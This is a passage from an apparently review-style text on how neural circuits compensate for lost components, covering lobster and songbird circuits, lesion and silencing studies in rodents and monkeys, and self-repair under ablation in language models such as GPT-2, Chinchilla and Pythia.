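Compensation of this kind is possible only if more than one combination of settings gives the same activity. In the example at the start, a strength of 1 with an input of 5 and a strength of 2 with an input of 2.5 both gave a rate of 5. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) investigated how many such combinations a realistic circuit might have. They simulated the network in the lobster's stomatogastric ganglion that produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three types of neuron fire bursts in a fixed order.

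Prinz and colleagues built a model with three neurons, one of each type, and seven synapses. They chose five versions of two of the neurons and six of the third, which gives 150 combinations, and five or six strengths for each synapse, which gives 135,000. They simulated all 20,250,000 possible networks, and about 20% produced bursts in the right order. For a stricter test, they measured 15 features of the rhythm in 99 lobsters, such as the length of each burst. In 452,516 of the simulated networks, or 2.2%, all 15 features fell within the normal range.

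These networks otherwise differed widely. All 150 combinations of neurons occurred among them, and six of the seven synapses ranged from absent to extremely strong. The seventh was almost always weak, as it is in real lobsters. Even among networks that differed by less than 10% in every feature of the rhythm, most synaptic strengths varied over the whole range.

Almost 98% of the networks failed the strict test, so the settings still mattered. The same synaptic strengths could give a normal rhythm with one set of neurons and silence or irregular bursts with another. If one setting changed at random in a lobster, others would therefore often need to change to keep the rhythm.

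The simulation shows degeneracy but not compensation, because each network's settings stayed fixed. It also cannot establish that real lobsters use the whole range of working solutions. *Models Wagging the Dog* questions whether a database of models is suitable for deciding how animals build their circuits. Prinz and colleagues do cite measurements from real neurons in which the conductance of a given current varied severalfold between animals, even in the same identified cell. They also acknowledge that a circuit that must work under many different chemical signals might have fewer usable settings than their simulation found.

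Prinz and colleagues suggest that animals may regulate the performance of the whole network more tightly than the activity of its parts. They leave open whether rules within each cell could achieve this. In some of their failed networks, all three neurons fired regular bursts but two fired in the wrong order, so a neuron that monitored only its own average activity might detect nothing wrong.

Páscoa dos Santos and Verschure (2025), in *Metastable dynamics emerge from local excitatory–inhibitory homeostasis in the cortex at rest*, modeled the human cortex as 78 regions with the same target firing rate. The model could reach that rate by adjusting excitatory synapses, inhibitory synapses, intrinsic excitability or a combination of these. Only versions that adjusted all three reproduced the patterns of activity measured in people at rest, which suggests that how the average rate is held at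 its target matters as well as the rate itself. But the researchers calculated the settings that would give the target rate and did not simulate the feedback, so their result does not show that neurons could find those settings. They had earlier proposed, in *Excitatory-Inhibitory Homeostasis and Diaschisis* (2022), that homeostasis contributes to recovery after a stroke.

### When regulation fails or does harm

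A homeostatic response may reach a limit. *Changes in presynaptic gene expression during homeostatic compensation at a central synapse* describes an experiment in which researchers suppressed the activity of neurons in the smell pathway of adult flies and examined the neurons that send signals to them. After 12 hours, the sending neurons had changed the expression of many genes, including some involved in transmitter release. From 48 hours onwards, the changes mainly affected genes involved in energy use, protein maintenance and stress. The researchers inferred that the system had reached its homeostatic limits. This is plausible, but gene expression alone does not show how much of the lost signalling the neurons had restored.

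Regulation can also make the original problem worse. Suppose that a neuron uses one internal signal to control two conductances, an excitatory one, e, and an opposing one, o, and always sets them to the same value. Let its firing rate be

A = 4 + 3e − o

with a target of 10. In the healthy neuron e and o are both 3, and the rate is 4 + 9 − 3 = 10. If a mutation removes o, the rate rises to 13. The neuron responds by lowering e to 2, which brings the rate back to 10.

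If a mutation removes e instead, the rate falls to 1. Integral feedback again increases whatever the signal controls, but only o is left, so each increase lowers the rate further. The mutation has turned negative feedback into positive feedback. Because the error never disappears, the correction continues, and the neuron falls silent once o reaches 4. Without regulation, it would have kept firing at a rate of 1.

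This kind of pathological compensation can occur even when the regulating mechanism works normally. The same rule restores the neuron's activity after one mutation and silences it after another, depending on which conductance is missing. We therefore can't predict how a neuron will respond to one loss from how well it compensates for a different one.

The lobster neurons show a milder version of the risk. Their rise in I_h was useful when it offset extra I_A. But when MacLean and colleagues injected the mutant Shal, I_h rose without any extra I_A to offset, so the correction would have tended to disturb the neurons' firing.

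Some responses to lost input are not homeostatic. In *Visual activity enhances neuronal excitability in thalamic relay neurons* (2025), researchers closed one eye of young rats for ten days and then tested neurons in the thalamus, which relay signals from the eyes to the visual cortex. The deprived neurons were harder to excite than those that served the open eye, needing 82 picoamperes of current to fire compared with 51. Homeostasis should have made them easier to excite. If the same change occurs in a behaving animal, it would further reduce the input to the visual cortex and leave the cortex with a larger loss to offset.

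## What happens when part of a brain is silenced

When an experimenter silences a brain area, every area that receives its signals immediately loses that input. Neurons in those areas may need hours or days to return to their usual activity. An animal that fails at a task minutes after the silencing might therefore succeed a week later, even if the silenced area never recovers.

### Skills that survive a lesion but not a brief inactivation

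*Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) tested this possibility in rats and songbirds. The researchers trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, for water. Each rat settled into its own precise sequence of paw movements. Earlier experiments had shown that rats keep this skill after their motor cortex is permanently destroyed. The researchers then injected the motor cortex of five trained rats with muscimol, a drug that silences neurons by activating inhibitory receptors. They estimated that the drug reached far less tissue than the earlier lesions had destroyed. Even so, the rats' success rate fell sharply and their paw movements lost their usual form.

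The researchers later destroyed the motor cortex of one of these rats, and ten days after the operation the rat performed as well as before. In five other rats, optogenetic stimulation of motor cortex also disrupted the skill, although the same stimulation caused no visible movement when the rats were at rest.

The rats recovered without practising between the lesion and the test, so neuroscientists' usual explanation, that other areas take over as the animal relearns the skill through practice, does not apply. Otchy and colleagues propose that areas below the cortex can produce the skill on their own, but that a sudden change in their input from motor cortex temporarily disrupts them. This was hard to test in rats because nobody knew which areas these were.

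The song circuit of the zebra finch is much better understood. A small area called Nif sends excitatory signals to HVC, a premotor area thought to set the timing of the song. Otchy and colleagues destroyed Nif on both sides in five birds. When the birds resumed singing two days later, their songs were close to the originals. But when the drug muscimol silenced Nif, birds that sang within about 20 minutes produced something like the babbling of juveniles, or of adults without an HVC. The same dose injected above Nif, closer to HVC, had no effect on song, so the drug leaking into HVC could not explain the result.

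The researchers used an electric current to destroy Nif on one side while recording from HVC on the same side. The current destroyed more than 80% of Nif in four of eleven birds. In those four, spontaneous activity in HVC dropped at once and then recovered with a time constant of 3.4 hours (the time taken to regain about 63% of the loss). The birds resumed singing after a little over an hour, and some of their first songs were badly degraded. The pattern of HVC activity did not resemble the original, even during songs that did. By the second day the song was reliably back, and by the third the HVC pattern differed from the original no more than ordinary drift in the recordings would explain.

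The strength of HVC activity recovered mainly by day, when the birds were awake, but its temporal pattern recovered mainly overnight. These four birds sang while HVC was recovering, so practice could have helped them. Practice is unlikely to explain the recovery of the birds that lost Nif on both sides, because they did not sing at all until their songs returned.

Otchy and colleagues simulated HVC as a chain in which each group of neurons triggers the next. Without input from Nif, many neurons failed to reach their firing threshold, and activity moved along the chain more slowly or stopped before the end. The simulated neurons then lowered their thresholds until they fired at their earlier rates, and the chain ran to completion again. Real birds also sang more slowly and broke off early after the lesion, and both effects faded over the following days. This similarity supports a homeostatic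 explanation but doesn't identify the mechanism, because the simulation recovered in much the same way when the neurons adjusted their synapses or electrical resistance instead.

A sudden change in Nif's input does not always disrupt the song. In *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences*, researchers used 200-millisecond pulses of light to disturb the endings of Nif's axons in HVC. Longer pulses of this kind changed HVC activity in anaesthetised birds, but the short pulses had no detectable effect on the songs of four birds. HVC may tolerate a short disturbance but not the much longer loss of input that muscimol causes.

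### Disturbance far from a lesion

The fall in HVC activity is an example of diaschisis, a term that Konstantin von Monakow introduced in the early twentieth century for a loss of excitability in areas far from a brain lesion. Researchers now also use it for changes in functional connectivity, usually measured as the correlation between the activity of two areas over time. In their 2022 review, Páscoa dos Santos and Verschure explain that diaschisis is to be expected after a stroke because almost all long-range connections in the human cortex are excitatory. When an area dies, the areas that received its connections lose excitation.

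The review describes patients with damage to one attention network who had weaker connectivity between the left and right halves of another, undamaged network. Patients with weaker connectivity neglected one side of space more, and the connectivity returned to normal after six months. Other studies found that inhibition decreased across the cortex after a stroke, and that patients with a larger decrease recovered more movement. Homeostasis would produce such a decrease in areas that had lost excitation. But a correlation across patients can't show that the decrease caused the recovery.

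Activity far from an injury can also change a lot without affecting behaviour. *Rapid and Bihemispheric Reorganization of Neuronal Activity in Premotor Cortex* reports that after a brain injury in monkeys, activity in the premotor cortex of the injured hemisphere fell. It fell more during movements of the unaffected arm than during movements of the weakened one, even though the muscles of the unaffected arm worked as before.

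Simulations can test whether homeostasis would be enough to repair such disturbances. Páscoa dos Santos, Vohryzek and Verschure (2023), in *Multiscale effects of excitatory-inhibitory homeostasis in lesioned cortical networks*, modelled the human cortex as 78 connected areas, each with an excitatory and an inhibitory population. The strength c of the inhibition within an area changed according to

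τ dc/dt = r_I (r_E − ρ)

where r_E and r_I are the firing rates of the two populations, ρ is the target for r_E, and τ sets the speed. This is integral feedback again, except that a neuron population which fires below its target weakens its inhibition instead of strengthening its excitatory synapses.

The researchers cut all the connections of one area in the model and measured the network before and after inhibition readjusted. The lesion reduced modularity, the degree to which a network divides into tightly connected groups with few links between them. The readjustment restored modularity and raised excitability across much of the cortex, but it did not restore the way activity varied over time. Homeostatic inhibition could therefore account for part of what happens in patients. However, the model did not simulate behaviour, so it could not test behavioural recovery, and it included no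 other form of plasticity.

Chakraborty, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *Structural-and-dynamical similarity predicts compensatory brain areas driving the post-lesion functional recovery mechanism*, used a similar model to ask which areas would compensate for a lost one. They scored how similarly each area was wired to the lost one by dividing the number of connections the two share by the number that either has, ignoring connection strengths. If two areas each connect to four others and have three of these in common, their score is 3/5. They then looked for areas whose inhibition changed most and took longest to settle after the simulated lesion, and they argue that similar wiring helps to predict which areas these are. The simulation doesn't show that these areas compensate, because an area that has lost a lot of input must readjust a lot to reach its own target rate, whether or not it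 takes over any of the lost area's work.

### Instructive and permissive areas

Otchy and colleagues apply to brain areas a distinction that geneticists use for genes. An area is *instructive* for a behaviour if it contributes information or computation that the rest of the system cannot get elsewhere. It is *permissive* if the behaviour needs the area to be active at the time but takes no essential information from it. On their account, Nif is permissive for singing a learned song, and motor cortex is permissive for performing the lever sequence. Both areas may be instructive for other things. For instance, rats need motor cortex to learn the lever sequence.

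An animal may recover from a lesion because another brain area has taken over, so recovery alone does not show that the lesioned area was permissive. Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, describe two cases that are hard to classify. Mice recovered a whisker-based skill within about two days of losing the relevant sensory cortex, but only through experience with the task. Mice that had learned to tell tones apart recovered within hours of a lesion to auditory cortex, but not during equally long optogenetic silencing.

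Lesions also have side effects. When Quintana and colleagues destroyed the primary visual cortex (V1) of mice, the animals became much worse at detecting faint patterns, then recovered most of the ability within about a week. But by then, many neurons in the visual thalamus, which sends signals to V1, had died. The remaining deficit could have come from the loss of V1 or of those neurons.

Quintana and colleagues therefore silenced V1 with light in three stages: on a third of trials, then throughout every session for six days, then on a third of trials again. The table shows the results that four explanations predict.

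| Role of the area | Silenced on some trials | Silenced all session | Silenced on some trials again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | Deficit | Recovery | Little or no deficit |
| Instructive, with permanent relearning elsewhere | Deficit | Recovery | Little or no deficit |
| Instructive, with a temporary substitute | Deficit | Recovery | Deficit |
| Instructive, with no substitute | Deficit | No recovery | Deficit |

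The mice's results matched the third row. They did badly when V1 was silenced on some trials, recovered on the first full day of continuous silencing, and did badly again on the first day of the last stage. Quintana and colleagues conclude that V1 is the default route for detecting the patterns and that other areas can replace it. If the deficit had not returned, the result would have been harder to interpret, because the predictions in the first two rows are the same.

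A permissive area could also produce this result if the homeostatic adjustment wore off whenever V1 was active again. The mice would then have had to readjust every day, because V1 worked normally between sessions. Quintana and colleagues found that performance in the first fifth of a session was no worse than at the end of the previous one. But a fifth of an average session is about 11 minutes, so they could have missed an adjustment that took only a minute or two. The light also reduced firing in V1 by about 76%, and the mice might have learned to use the activity that remained.

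The two papers use "instructive" in slightly different senses. V1 doesn't meet Otchy and colleagues' definition if other areas can supply the information it normally supplies. Quintana and colleagues still count it as instructive because the mice rely on it whenever they can. An experimenter needs Quintana and colleagues' sense to study how the intact brain performs a task, and Otchy and colleagues' sense to study what the brain can do without.

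### When other areas take over

A direct way to find which brain area compensates for a lost one is to remove that area as well. *Methods matter* describes the classic case in monkeys, where the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus can each trigger rapid eye movements. Destroying either area impairs these movements only temporarily, but destroying both impairs them permanently.

*Interhemispherically dynamic representation of an eye movement-related activity in mouse frontal cortex* reports that one hemisphere of a mouse's brain can compensate for the other. At first, suppressing the secondary motor cortex on one side delayed eye movements towards the other side, raising the average reaction time from 0.89 to 1.69 seconds. After about four days of this, suppression no longer caused a significant delay. The researchers then suppressed the same area in both hemispheres, and the delay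 returned. The intact hemisphere had not prevented the delay on the first day, so the mice must have changed how they used it.

Compensation in monkeys can be quicker. When Jeurissen and colleagues silenced LIP in one hemisphere, the monkeys became biased against targets on the opposite side, but the bias faded within a session. It also appeared and faded in a second task, in which monkeys judged which of two targets had appeared first. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, the bias was weaker at the start of later sessions, so some of the compensation lasted from day to day.

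The monkeys' compensation was specific to the task. When the researchers offered two of them a pair of treats at the end of a session, both still strongly preferred the treat on the same side as the silenced LIP. This is hard to explain if neurons had simply returned to their usual firing rates. Jeurissen and colleagues don't know which neurons were responsible for the compensation, but they suggest the rest of LIP, the LIP in the other hemisphere, or other areas with similar responses, such as the frontal eye field.

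Brain imaging has identified some areas that may compensate for a silenced one. *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates* describes a study in which monkeys with the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) silenced in one hemisphere sometimes still chose the target on the affected side. On those trials, several areas in both hemispheres were more active. As in studies of ageing, the extra activity alone does not establish compensation.

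Fetsch, Odean and colleagues (2018), in *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*, found signs of compensation within a single trial. MT is a visual area whose neurons respond to motion, each preferring a particular direction. The researchers used light to suppress small clusters of neurons with the same preference while two monkeys judged which way dots were moving. When the light reduced activity by more than about 45%, the monkeys chose the neurons' preferred direction less often, as if about 2% fewer of the dots had been moving that way. Their confidence shifted similarly.

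The effect weakened over tens of minutes. It was also nearly absent when the dots and the suppression lasted longer than 350 milliseconds. Fetsch and colleagues suggest that later areas changed how they used the signals from MT. If the light had only removed a constant part of the motion signal, longer viewing would not have helped, because the loss would have accumulated along with the remaining evidence.

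New activity does not always preserve the original function. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* describes an experiment in which researchers labelled hippocampal neurons that had been active in a place where animals received cocaine. When the researchers silenced these neurons with light, other neurons that had been quiet became active, but the animals lost their preference for the place. The second set replaced some of the lost activity but, judging by the animals' behaviour, did not compensate for the lost memory.

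### Compensation without changing a synapse

Barrett, Denève and Machens (2016), in *Optimal compensation for neuron loss*, show how a group of neurons could compensate almost at once. Suppose two neurons represent a signal of 300 by the sum of their firing rates, each firing 150 times a second. If one dies, the sum falls to 150. A later area could double the weight it gives to the surviving neuron, or the survivor could double its own rate. Barrett and colleagues study the second solution, which doesn't require the later area to change.

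They assume that the network's firing rates minimise

E = (x − x̂)² + βC(r)

where x̂ is the value that a later area reads out, C(r) is the cost of firing at rates r, and β is the weight of that cost. In the two-neuron case they take the cost to be the sum of the squared rates, which is lowest when the neurons share the work equally. With β = 0.01, the best rates are about 149.3 for each neuron, giving a readout of 298.5. If one neuron dies, the best rate for the other is about 297.0. The readout drops by only 1.5, although the network has lost half its neurons.

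Inhibition produces the new rates. The signal excites both neurons, and every spike from either one inhibits both. Each neuron's voltage is therefore proportional to x − x̂, the part of the signal that the spikes so far have not accounted for. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, which raises x̂ and lowers both voltages. The two neurons normally take turns. If one dies, the other no longer receives its inhibition, so it reaches the threshold and fires twice as often, without any change to its synapses. Unlike a single pass through a transformer, this network has a true feedback loop, because its output returns as inhibition and the neurons respond to the remaining error.

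In a larger simulation with 80 excitatory and 20 inhibitory neurons, the readout stayed accurate after the researchers removed three quarters of the excitatory neurons. It also stayed accurate after they removed three quarters of the inhibitory neurons, because the remaining inhibitory ones fired more.

Compensation failed at what Barrett and colleagues call the recovery boundary, where excitation and inhibition no longer balance. They simulated 32 neurons representing two signals, each of which could be positive or negative. The network compensated for the loss of a quarter of its neurons. When it lost half, including all those with negative weights for one signal, it could no longer represent negative values of that signal. Firing rates cannot fall below zero, so no change in the surviving neurons' rates could have helped. The network could lose many more neurons before compensation failed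 if the losses were random, but fewer if each neuron had a maximum firing rate.

This is a prediction about networks wired in a particular way. Barrett and colleagues compare it with existing recordings from the visual cortex, the brainstem circuit that holds the eyes still, and the sensory system of crickets, and show that it can explain how neurons' responses changed after others were silenced. But such changes can have other causes. *Heterogeneous side effects of cortical inactivation in behaving animals* found that silencing neurons in monkey V1 increased the responses of some neighbouring neurons and suppressed those of others. A loss of inhibition would explain the increases, but the increases alone don't show that the remaining neurons still represented the image correctly.

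Most of the behavioural evidence also concerns slower changes than those in the model. If the neurons that Jeurissen and colleagues left working had compensated as the model describes, the monkeys would have shown no bias. The slow recovery of HVC is less of a problem for the model, because destroying Nif removes an input to HVC but leaves HVC's own neurons in place. The within-trial effect in MT comes closest to the model's immediate compensation, but 350 milliseconds is long enough for other areas to respond. The model may also help to explain why some experiments, such as the one on LIP by Katz and colleagues, find no deficit, since immediate compensation would leave the animal's behaviour unchanged.

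### A song that returned without its original activity

Losing inhibitory neurons disrupted zebra finches much more than it disrupted the simulated network. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, Torok, Luebbert and colleagues (2023) used a virus to give inhibitory neurons in HVC a toxin that permanently stops them from releasing transmitter. The birds sang normally for a day or two, presumably because the toxin took time to build up. Within ten days their songs no longer resembled the originals at all. The old structure began to reappear after 40 to 50 days, and by about day 70 the songs were very similar to those from before the injection.

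If HVC resembles Barrett and colleagues' network, the toxin must have pushed it beyond the recovery boundary, and something slower than a change in firing rates then restored the song. Practice may have helped, since the birds kept singing throughout.

Activity in HVC only partly returned to normal. At night, HVC showed unusually large swings in voltage, which were most frequent when the song was at its worst and returned to their usual rate by about day 50. But slow oscillations were still abnormally strong at day 70. The neurons' firing rates were too high in the first few days, had fallen below normal by day 20 and were still low when the song had recovered. Firing in RA, the motor area that HVC drives, followed the opposite course and ended up too high.

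Torok and colleagues made these comparisons at night because the degraded songs varied too much to line up with one another. HVC may therefore have produced a pattern close to its original one while the birds sang. But its neurons had not returned to their usual level of activity at rest, so the song did not depend on that recovery.

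## Self-repair in a single pass through a language model

The zebra finches took weeks to recover their songs, and their synapses could change during that time. Researchers have measured self-repair in several families of language models within a single pass, while the weights stay fixed.

### Choosing the right name in GPT-2 small

The first clear case of self-repair came from sentences like the one about Mary and John, which stops after "John gave a drink to". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) called predicting the missing name indirect-object identification, because the name is the indirect object of "gave". They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, and the difference averaged 3.56 across all sentences.

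Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small solves the task in a way similar to listing the names (Mary, John, John), crossing out the one that occurs twice and giving the one that is left. Some attention heads signal that "John" has occurred before, and others use this signal to reduce later heads' attention to "John". Three heads near the end of the model, called name movers, then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. To check that these heads copy names, the researchers calculated what each would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

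The researchers then mean-ablated all three name movers at once to check that they had not missed any other copies. They took the averages from sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, so the ablation preserved the fact that these heads output a name, but not which name. To their surprise, the correct name's lead fell by only 5%.

When they searched again for heads that directly affected the logits, they found new ones, and they called the eight with the largest effect backup name movers. Before the ablation, only four of the eight closely resembled the name movers. Two others attended equally to both names and copied both. The remaining two copied the subject, "John", so they seem to favour the wrong answer in the intact model. Rushing and Nanda report that on a wider range of text, backup name movers sometimes move names even in the intact model.

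When Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers, the lead fell from 2.57 to 2.29, and the combined direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. (The lead in the intact model was smaller than in Wang and colleagues' experiment, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.) Gong and colleagues then removed the name movers again while holding the backups at their original outputs, and the lead fell by a further 0.57. The backups therefore meet all three criteria for compensation. This further drop is only about half of the rise in the backups' contribution, possibly because later components responded to the frozen backups.

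Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. An OR gate could produce such a result without either input changing, so the rise in the backups' contribution is better evidence of compensation than the joint damage is.

The backups also seem to respond specifically to the loss of these heads. Gong and colleagues found 16 other sets of three heads at similar depths whose removal did similar damage. When they removed one of these sets instead and ranked heads by how much more each mattered afterwards, the ranking picked out the eight backups no better than chance.

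There are probably more backups than these eight. Wang and colleagues assembled 26 heads, including the backups, into a circuit that kept 87% of the model's lead when they ablated all the other heads. But removing some sets of heads changed the circuit's lead and the whole model's lead by amounts that differed by as much as 3.09 logits, so the model must have had ways of doing the task that the circuit left out.

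### Whole layers in a 7-billion-parameter model

GPT-2 small is a very small model, and the name task is artificial. McGrath and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in their much larger Chinchilla model, using 1,209 prompts that require factual knowledge. One prompt is "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which the model should continue with "baseball". They recorded how much each attention and MLP layer contributed to the logit of the model's top-ranked token, then resample-ablated one layer and recorded the contributions again. They repeated this for every layer.

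In one example, McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18, and the contribution of attention layer 20 rose substantially. The other attention layers hardly changed. Many of the later MLP layers had been lowering the logit, and after the ablation they lowered it less. McGrath and colleagues named the compensation by a later attention layer the Hydra effect, after the monster in Greek myth that regrew its severed heads. Other researchers now often use the name for self-repair in general.

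McGrath and colleagues measured the combined response by adding up the changes in all later layers' contributions. For each ablated layer, they plotted this sum against the layer's direct effect, with one point per prompt, and fitted a straight line. The slope shows what fraction of the lost contribution the later layers restored. This fraction was about 70% at the middle layers. It was below 100% for every layer after the thirteenth, so ablating these layers still lowered the logit.

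The fit was closest at layer 23 of 32, where the line explained 92% of the variance in the downstream changes. This figure measures how predictable the later layers' response was, not how much of the loss they restored. For example, if a layer contributes 1, 2 and 3 logits on three prompts, and later layers restore 0.7, 1.4 and 2.1 logits after its ablation, the line explains all of the variance even though later layers restored only 70% of the loss.

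The relationship was weak at both ends of the model. Ablating an early layer often had a large total effect, but early layers contribute almost nothing directly to the logits, so later layers had little direct effect to restore. The last layers have few or no later layers that could compensate for their ablation.

The kind of response also changed with depth. Changes in attention layers contributed more after ablations in earlier layers, but after ablations at layer 23, almost the whole response came from MLP layers that lowered the logit less than before. Compensation was most predictable at layer 23, yet hardly any of it there consisted of one attention layer taking over from another, so the image of the Hydra fits this case poorly.

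Wang and colleagues had suggested that the backup heads were a result of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. DeepMind trained the Chinchilla model without dropout, and the model still repaired itself. McGrath and colleagues consider the dropout hypothesis disproved. Their result shows that self-repair can arise without dropout, but dropout could still strengthen self-repair in models trained with it.

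### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda tested whether self-repair also occurs outside such narrow sets of prompts. They ran Pythia-1B on a million tokens from its training dataset, resample-ablated each attention head in turn, and measured the change in the logit of the actual next token. They repeated this on other Pythia models, two sizes of GPT-2, and Llama-7B, in some cases with less text.

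For many heads in the later layers of all these families, ablating the head lowered the correct logit by less than the head's direct effect. The repair was usually partial, so the logit still fell. It occurred even for heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B, where only the final normalisation can respond to the ablation.

Rushing and Nanda got very noisy results from ablating single heads, though they had expected cleaner ones than McGrath and colleagues got from ablating whole layers. They plotted four heads of Pythia-410M over 5,000 tokens each. For two of the heads, the model showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. For the other two, the size of a head's direct effect on a token did not predict how much ablating the head changed the logit. One of these two had large direct effects, and Rushing and Nanda suggest that the model may repair its loss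 almost completely.

On some tokens the response exceeded the loss, and the model predicted the next token better without the head. An average can hide such differences between tokens. Suppose a head contributes 1.0 to the correct logit on each of two tokens, and ablating it lowers the logit by 0.8 on the first token and raises it by 0.2 on the second. Self-repair is then 20% of the head's direct effect on the first token and 120% on the second, which averages to 70%. Rushing and Nanda reject the idea that models repair all late heads by a fixed percentage. McGrath and colleagues' 70% is best read as an average for the middle layers of one model on one kind of prompt.

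### Induction heads as a possible exception

Rushing and Nanda mention that induction heads and previous-token heads do not seem to be repaired. An induction head continues a pattern from earlier in the text. If "Harry Potter" has already appeared and the text now reads "Harry", the head raises the logit of "Potter". To find the right position, it relies on previous-token heads, which record at each position what the preceding token was. Rushing and Nanda suggest that models may always need these heads for such basic tasks and so have no alternative to them, but they describe their evidence as anecdotal and give no measurements.

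*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) identifies the five strongest induction heads in each of several models by running the models on repeated blocks of random tokens. Mean-ablating these heads removed 63.7% of the model's gain on such text in the worst case, but only 4.7% in GPT-2-medium and 3.6% in GPT-2-large. The paper calls the two GPT-2 models extreme cases of compensation.

These small effects could also come from redundancy, since a model may have many more than five heads that do this work. In Pythia-2.8B, the five heads belong to a wider community of 443 heads, out of 1,024 in the model. Ablating that community destroyed 97.1% of the gain, whereas ablating 443 other heads destroyed only 2.9%. If GPT-2-large also has many induction heads, the rest could keep working exactly as before after the five are ablated. To test this, an experimenter could ablate the five and hold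 the rest at their original outputs, as Gong and colleagues did with the backup name movers.

In four of the models, the five heads did matter on their own. Removing them and removing the rest of the community separately did more total damage than removing both groups at once, the reverse of what happened with the name movers and their backups. If a function fully depended on both groups, removing either would destroy it, so the separate effects would add up to 200% while the joint effect would be only 100%. In these four models, the two groups seem to depend on each other more than they replace each other, which fits Rushing and Nanda's impression. Models may therefore differ in whether they can make up for lost induction heads.

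### Group ablations in an image classifier

Nearly all the evidence comes from transformers that process text. But Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, studied an image classifier that combines attention blocks with Mamba blocks. A Mamba block processes the patches of an image in order, updating an internal state after each one, instead of comparing the patches with each other directly.

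Disturbing a network may harm its performance, whatever information the disturbance removes. Kousar and Zia therefore paired every mean ablation with a control that disturbed the same block by the same amount, but shuffled the disturbance across the block's channels so that it no longer matched what the block had computed. In the smallest of the three MambaVision models, accuracy on 50,000 images was 82.19%, and removing a single block lowered it by between 0.08 and 1.13 percentage points. The shuffled disturbances did nearly the same damage, so these small losses mainly reflect how sensitive the network is at each position and are weak evidence of what the blocks compute.

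Removing a whole group of blocks at once did far more damage than the sum of the losses from removing each block alone. When Kousar and Zia removed the smallest model's six attention blocks one at a time, the losses added up to about 3.0 points. Removing all six together led to a loss of 20.6 points, 7.0 times as much. Across the three models and both types of block, this ratio ranged from 3.7 to 8.4.

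Part of this could arise simply because the disturbances in different blocks point in the same direction and add up in the residual stream. Shuffling each block differently would destroy that alignment, so Kousar and Zia ran a second control that used the same shuffle for all the blocks in a stage of the network. In this control, the joint damage was only 1.4 to 2.5 times the sum of the separate losses. Neither the size of the disturbances nor their alignment can explain the rest.

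Kousar and Zia describe the difference as compensation between blocks. But they did not measure whether the remaining blocks changed their outputs after one was removed, and redundant blocks that never changed could produce the same accuracies. Their experiment shows that groups of blocks carry information that single ablations miss, but it leaves open whether MambaVision also repairs itself.

Their results for pairs of blocks suggest that language-model researchers should not infer compensation from joint damage alone. In the four pairs that interacted most strongly, the aligned controls alone did 1.33 to 1.69 times as much damage together as separately, and only one pair did significantly more damage than its control. The name movers and their backups did 1.9 times as much damage together as separately, which would be weak evidence of compensation if Gong and colleagues had not also measured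 the backups' response.

### Larger and newer models

Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models on the indirect-object task. The models ranged from 410 million to 12 billion parameters and were trained on the same text in the same order. In each model, the researchers zero-ablated enough of the heads that copy the correct name to remove about 0.8 logits of direct contribution, then measured how far the correct name's lead fell on 2,000 new sentences. The last column of the table gives the difference between the contribution removed and the fall in the lead, as a share of the contribution removed.

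| Model | Direct contribution removed | Fall in the lead | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.797 | −0.067 | 108% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.795 | −0.226 | 128% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.756 | −0.027 | 104% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.888 | 0.476 | 46% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.829 | 0.561 | 32% |
| Pythia-12B | 0.851 | 0.581 | 32% |

The three smaller models overcompensated, so the correct name's lead was slightly larger after the ablation than before. The three larger models made up for less than half of the loss. Part of the difference comes from heads that suppress the correct name in the intact model. These heads are much stronger in Pythia-410M than in Pythia-12B.

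The larger models still have backups. When Gupta and colleagues held selected backup heads in Pythia-12B at their original outputs, the lead fell by about 0.30 logits more. However, the response was spread over many more heads, with 34 needed to account for at least 90% of the positive attention response in Pythia-12B, compared with one in Pythia-1B. Gupta and colleagues suggest that when many heads respond, some of their effects may partly cancel out, but they have not tested this.

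They found a similar trend with size in OPT, another family of open models. But all of these comparisons use the same task and only one trained model of each size. Other results don't follow the trend. Chinchilla 7B restored about 70% of the loss at its middle layers, more than twice the share in Pythia-6.9B, although McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers and tested factual recall. Removing the five strongest induction heads impaired GPT-2-large less than smaller models, but that comparison matched the number of heads rather than their contribution, and five heads are a smaller part of a larger model.

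Some evidence comes from newer models. Gupta and colleagues also measured repair in Llama 3.1 8B, and Ahmad and colleagues tested four instruction-tuned models (trained further to follow instructions) from different families. Gong and colleagues studied induction heads in eight models from six architecture families other than GPT-2. They removed some of these heads and identified other heads whose effect grew most as a result. In all eight models, these other heads helped account for the behaviour better than randomly chosen heads did, but in three, the next-strongest induction heads did at least as well.

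No one seems to have published measurements of single-pass self-repair in models much larger than 12 billion parameters, or in the leading commercial models. Pythia-410M and Pythia-12B differ so much on the same task that results from small models are a poor guide to how much a far larger model would repair.

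## The mechanisms that produce self-repair

When an experimenter removes the name mover heads from GPT-2 small, backup heads copy the name instead. Much of the self-repair in language models happens without a substitute component. The final normalization layer can scale up the signal that remains after an ablation, a component that opposed the lost signal can stop opposing it, and attention can shift to another token with similar content.

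### Normalisation

A transformer's final normalisation divides the residual stream by σ, which is proportional to the stream's length as a vector. Removing a component usually shortens this vector, so the model divides by a smaller number, which scales up the contributions of the remaining components.

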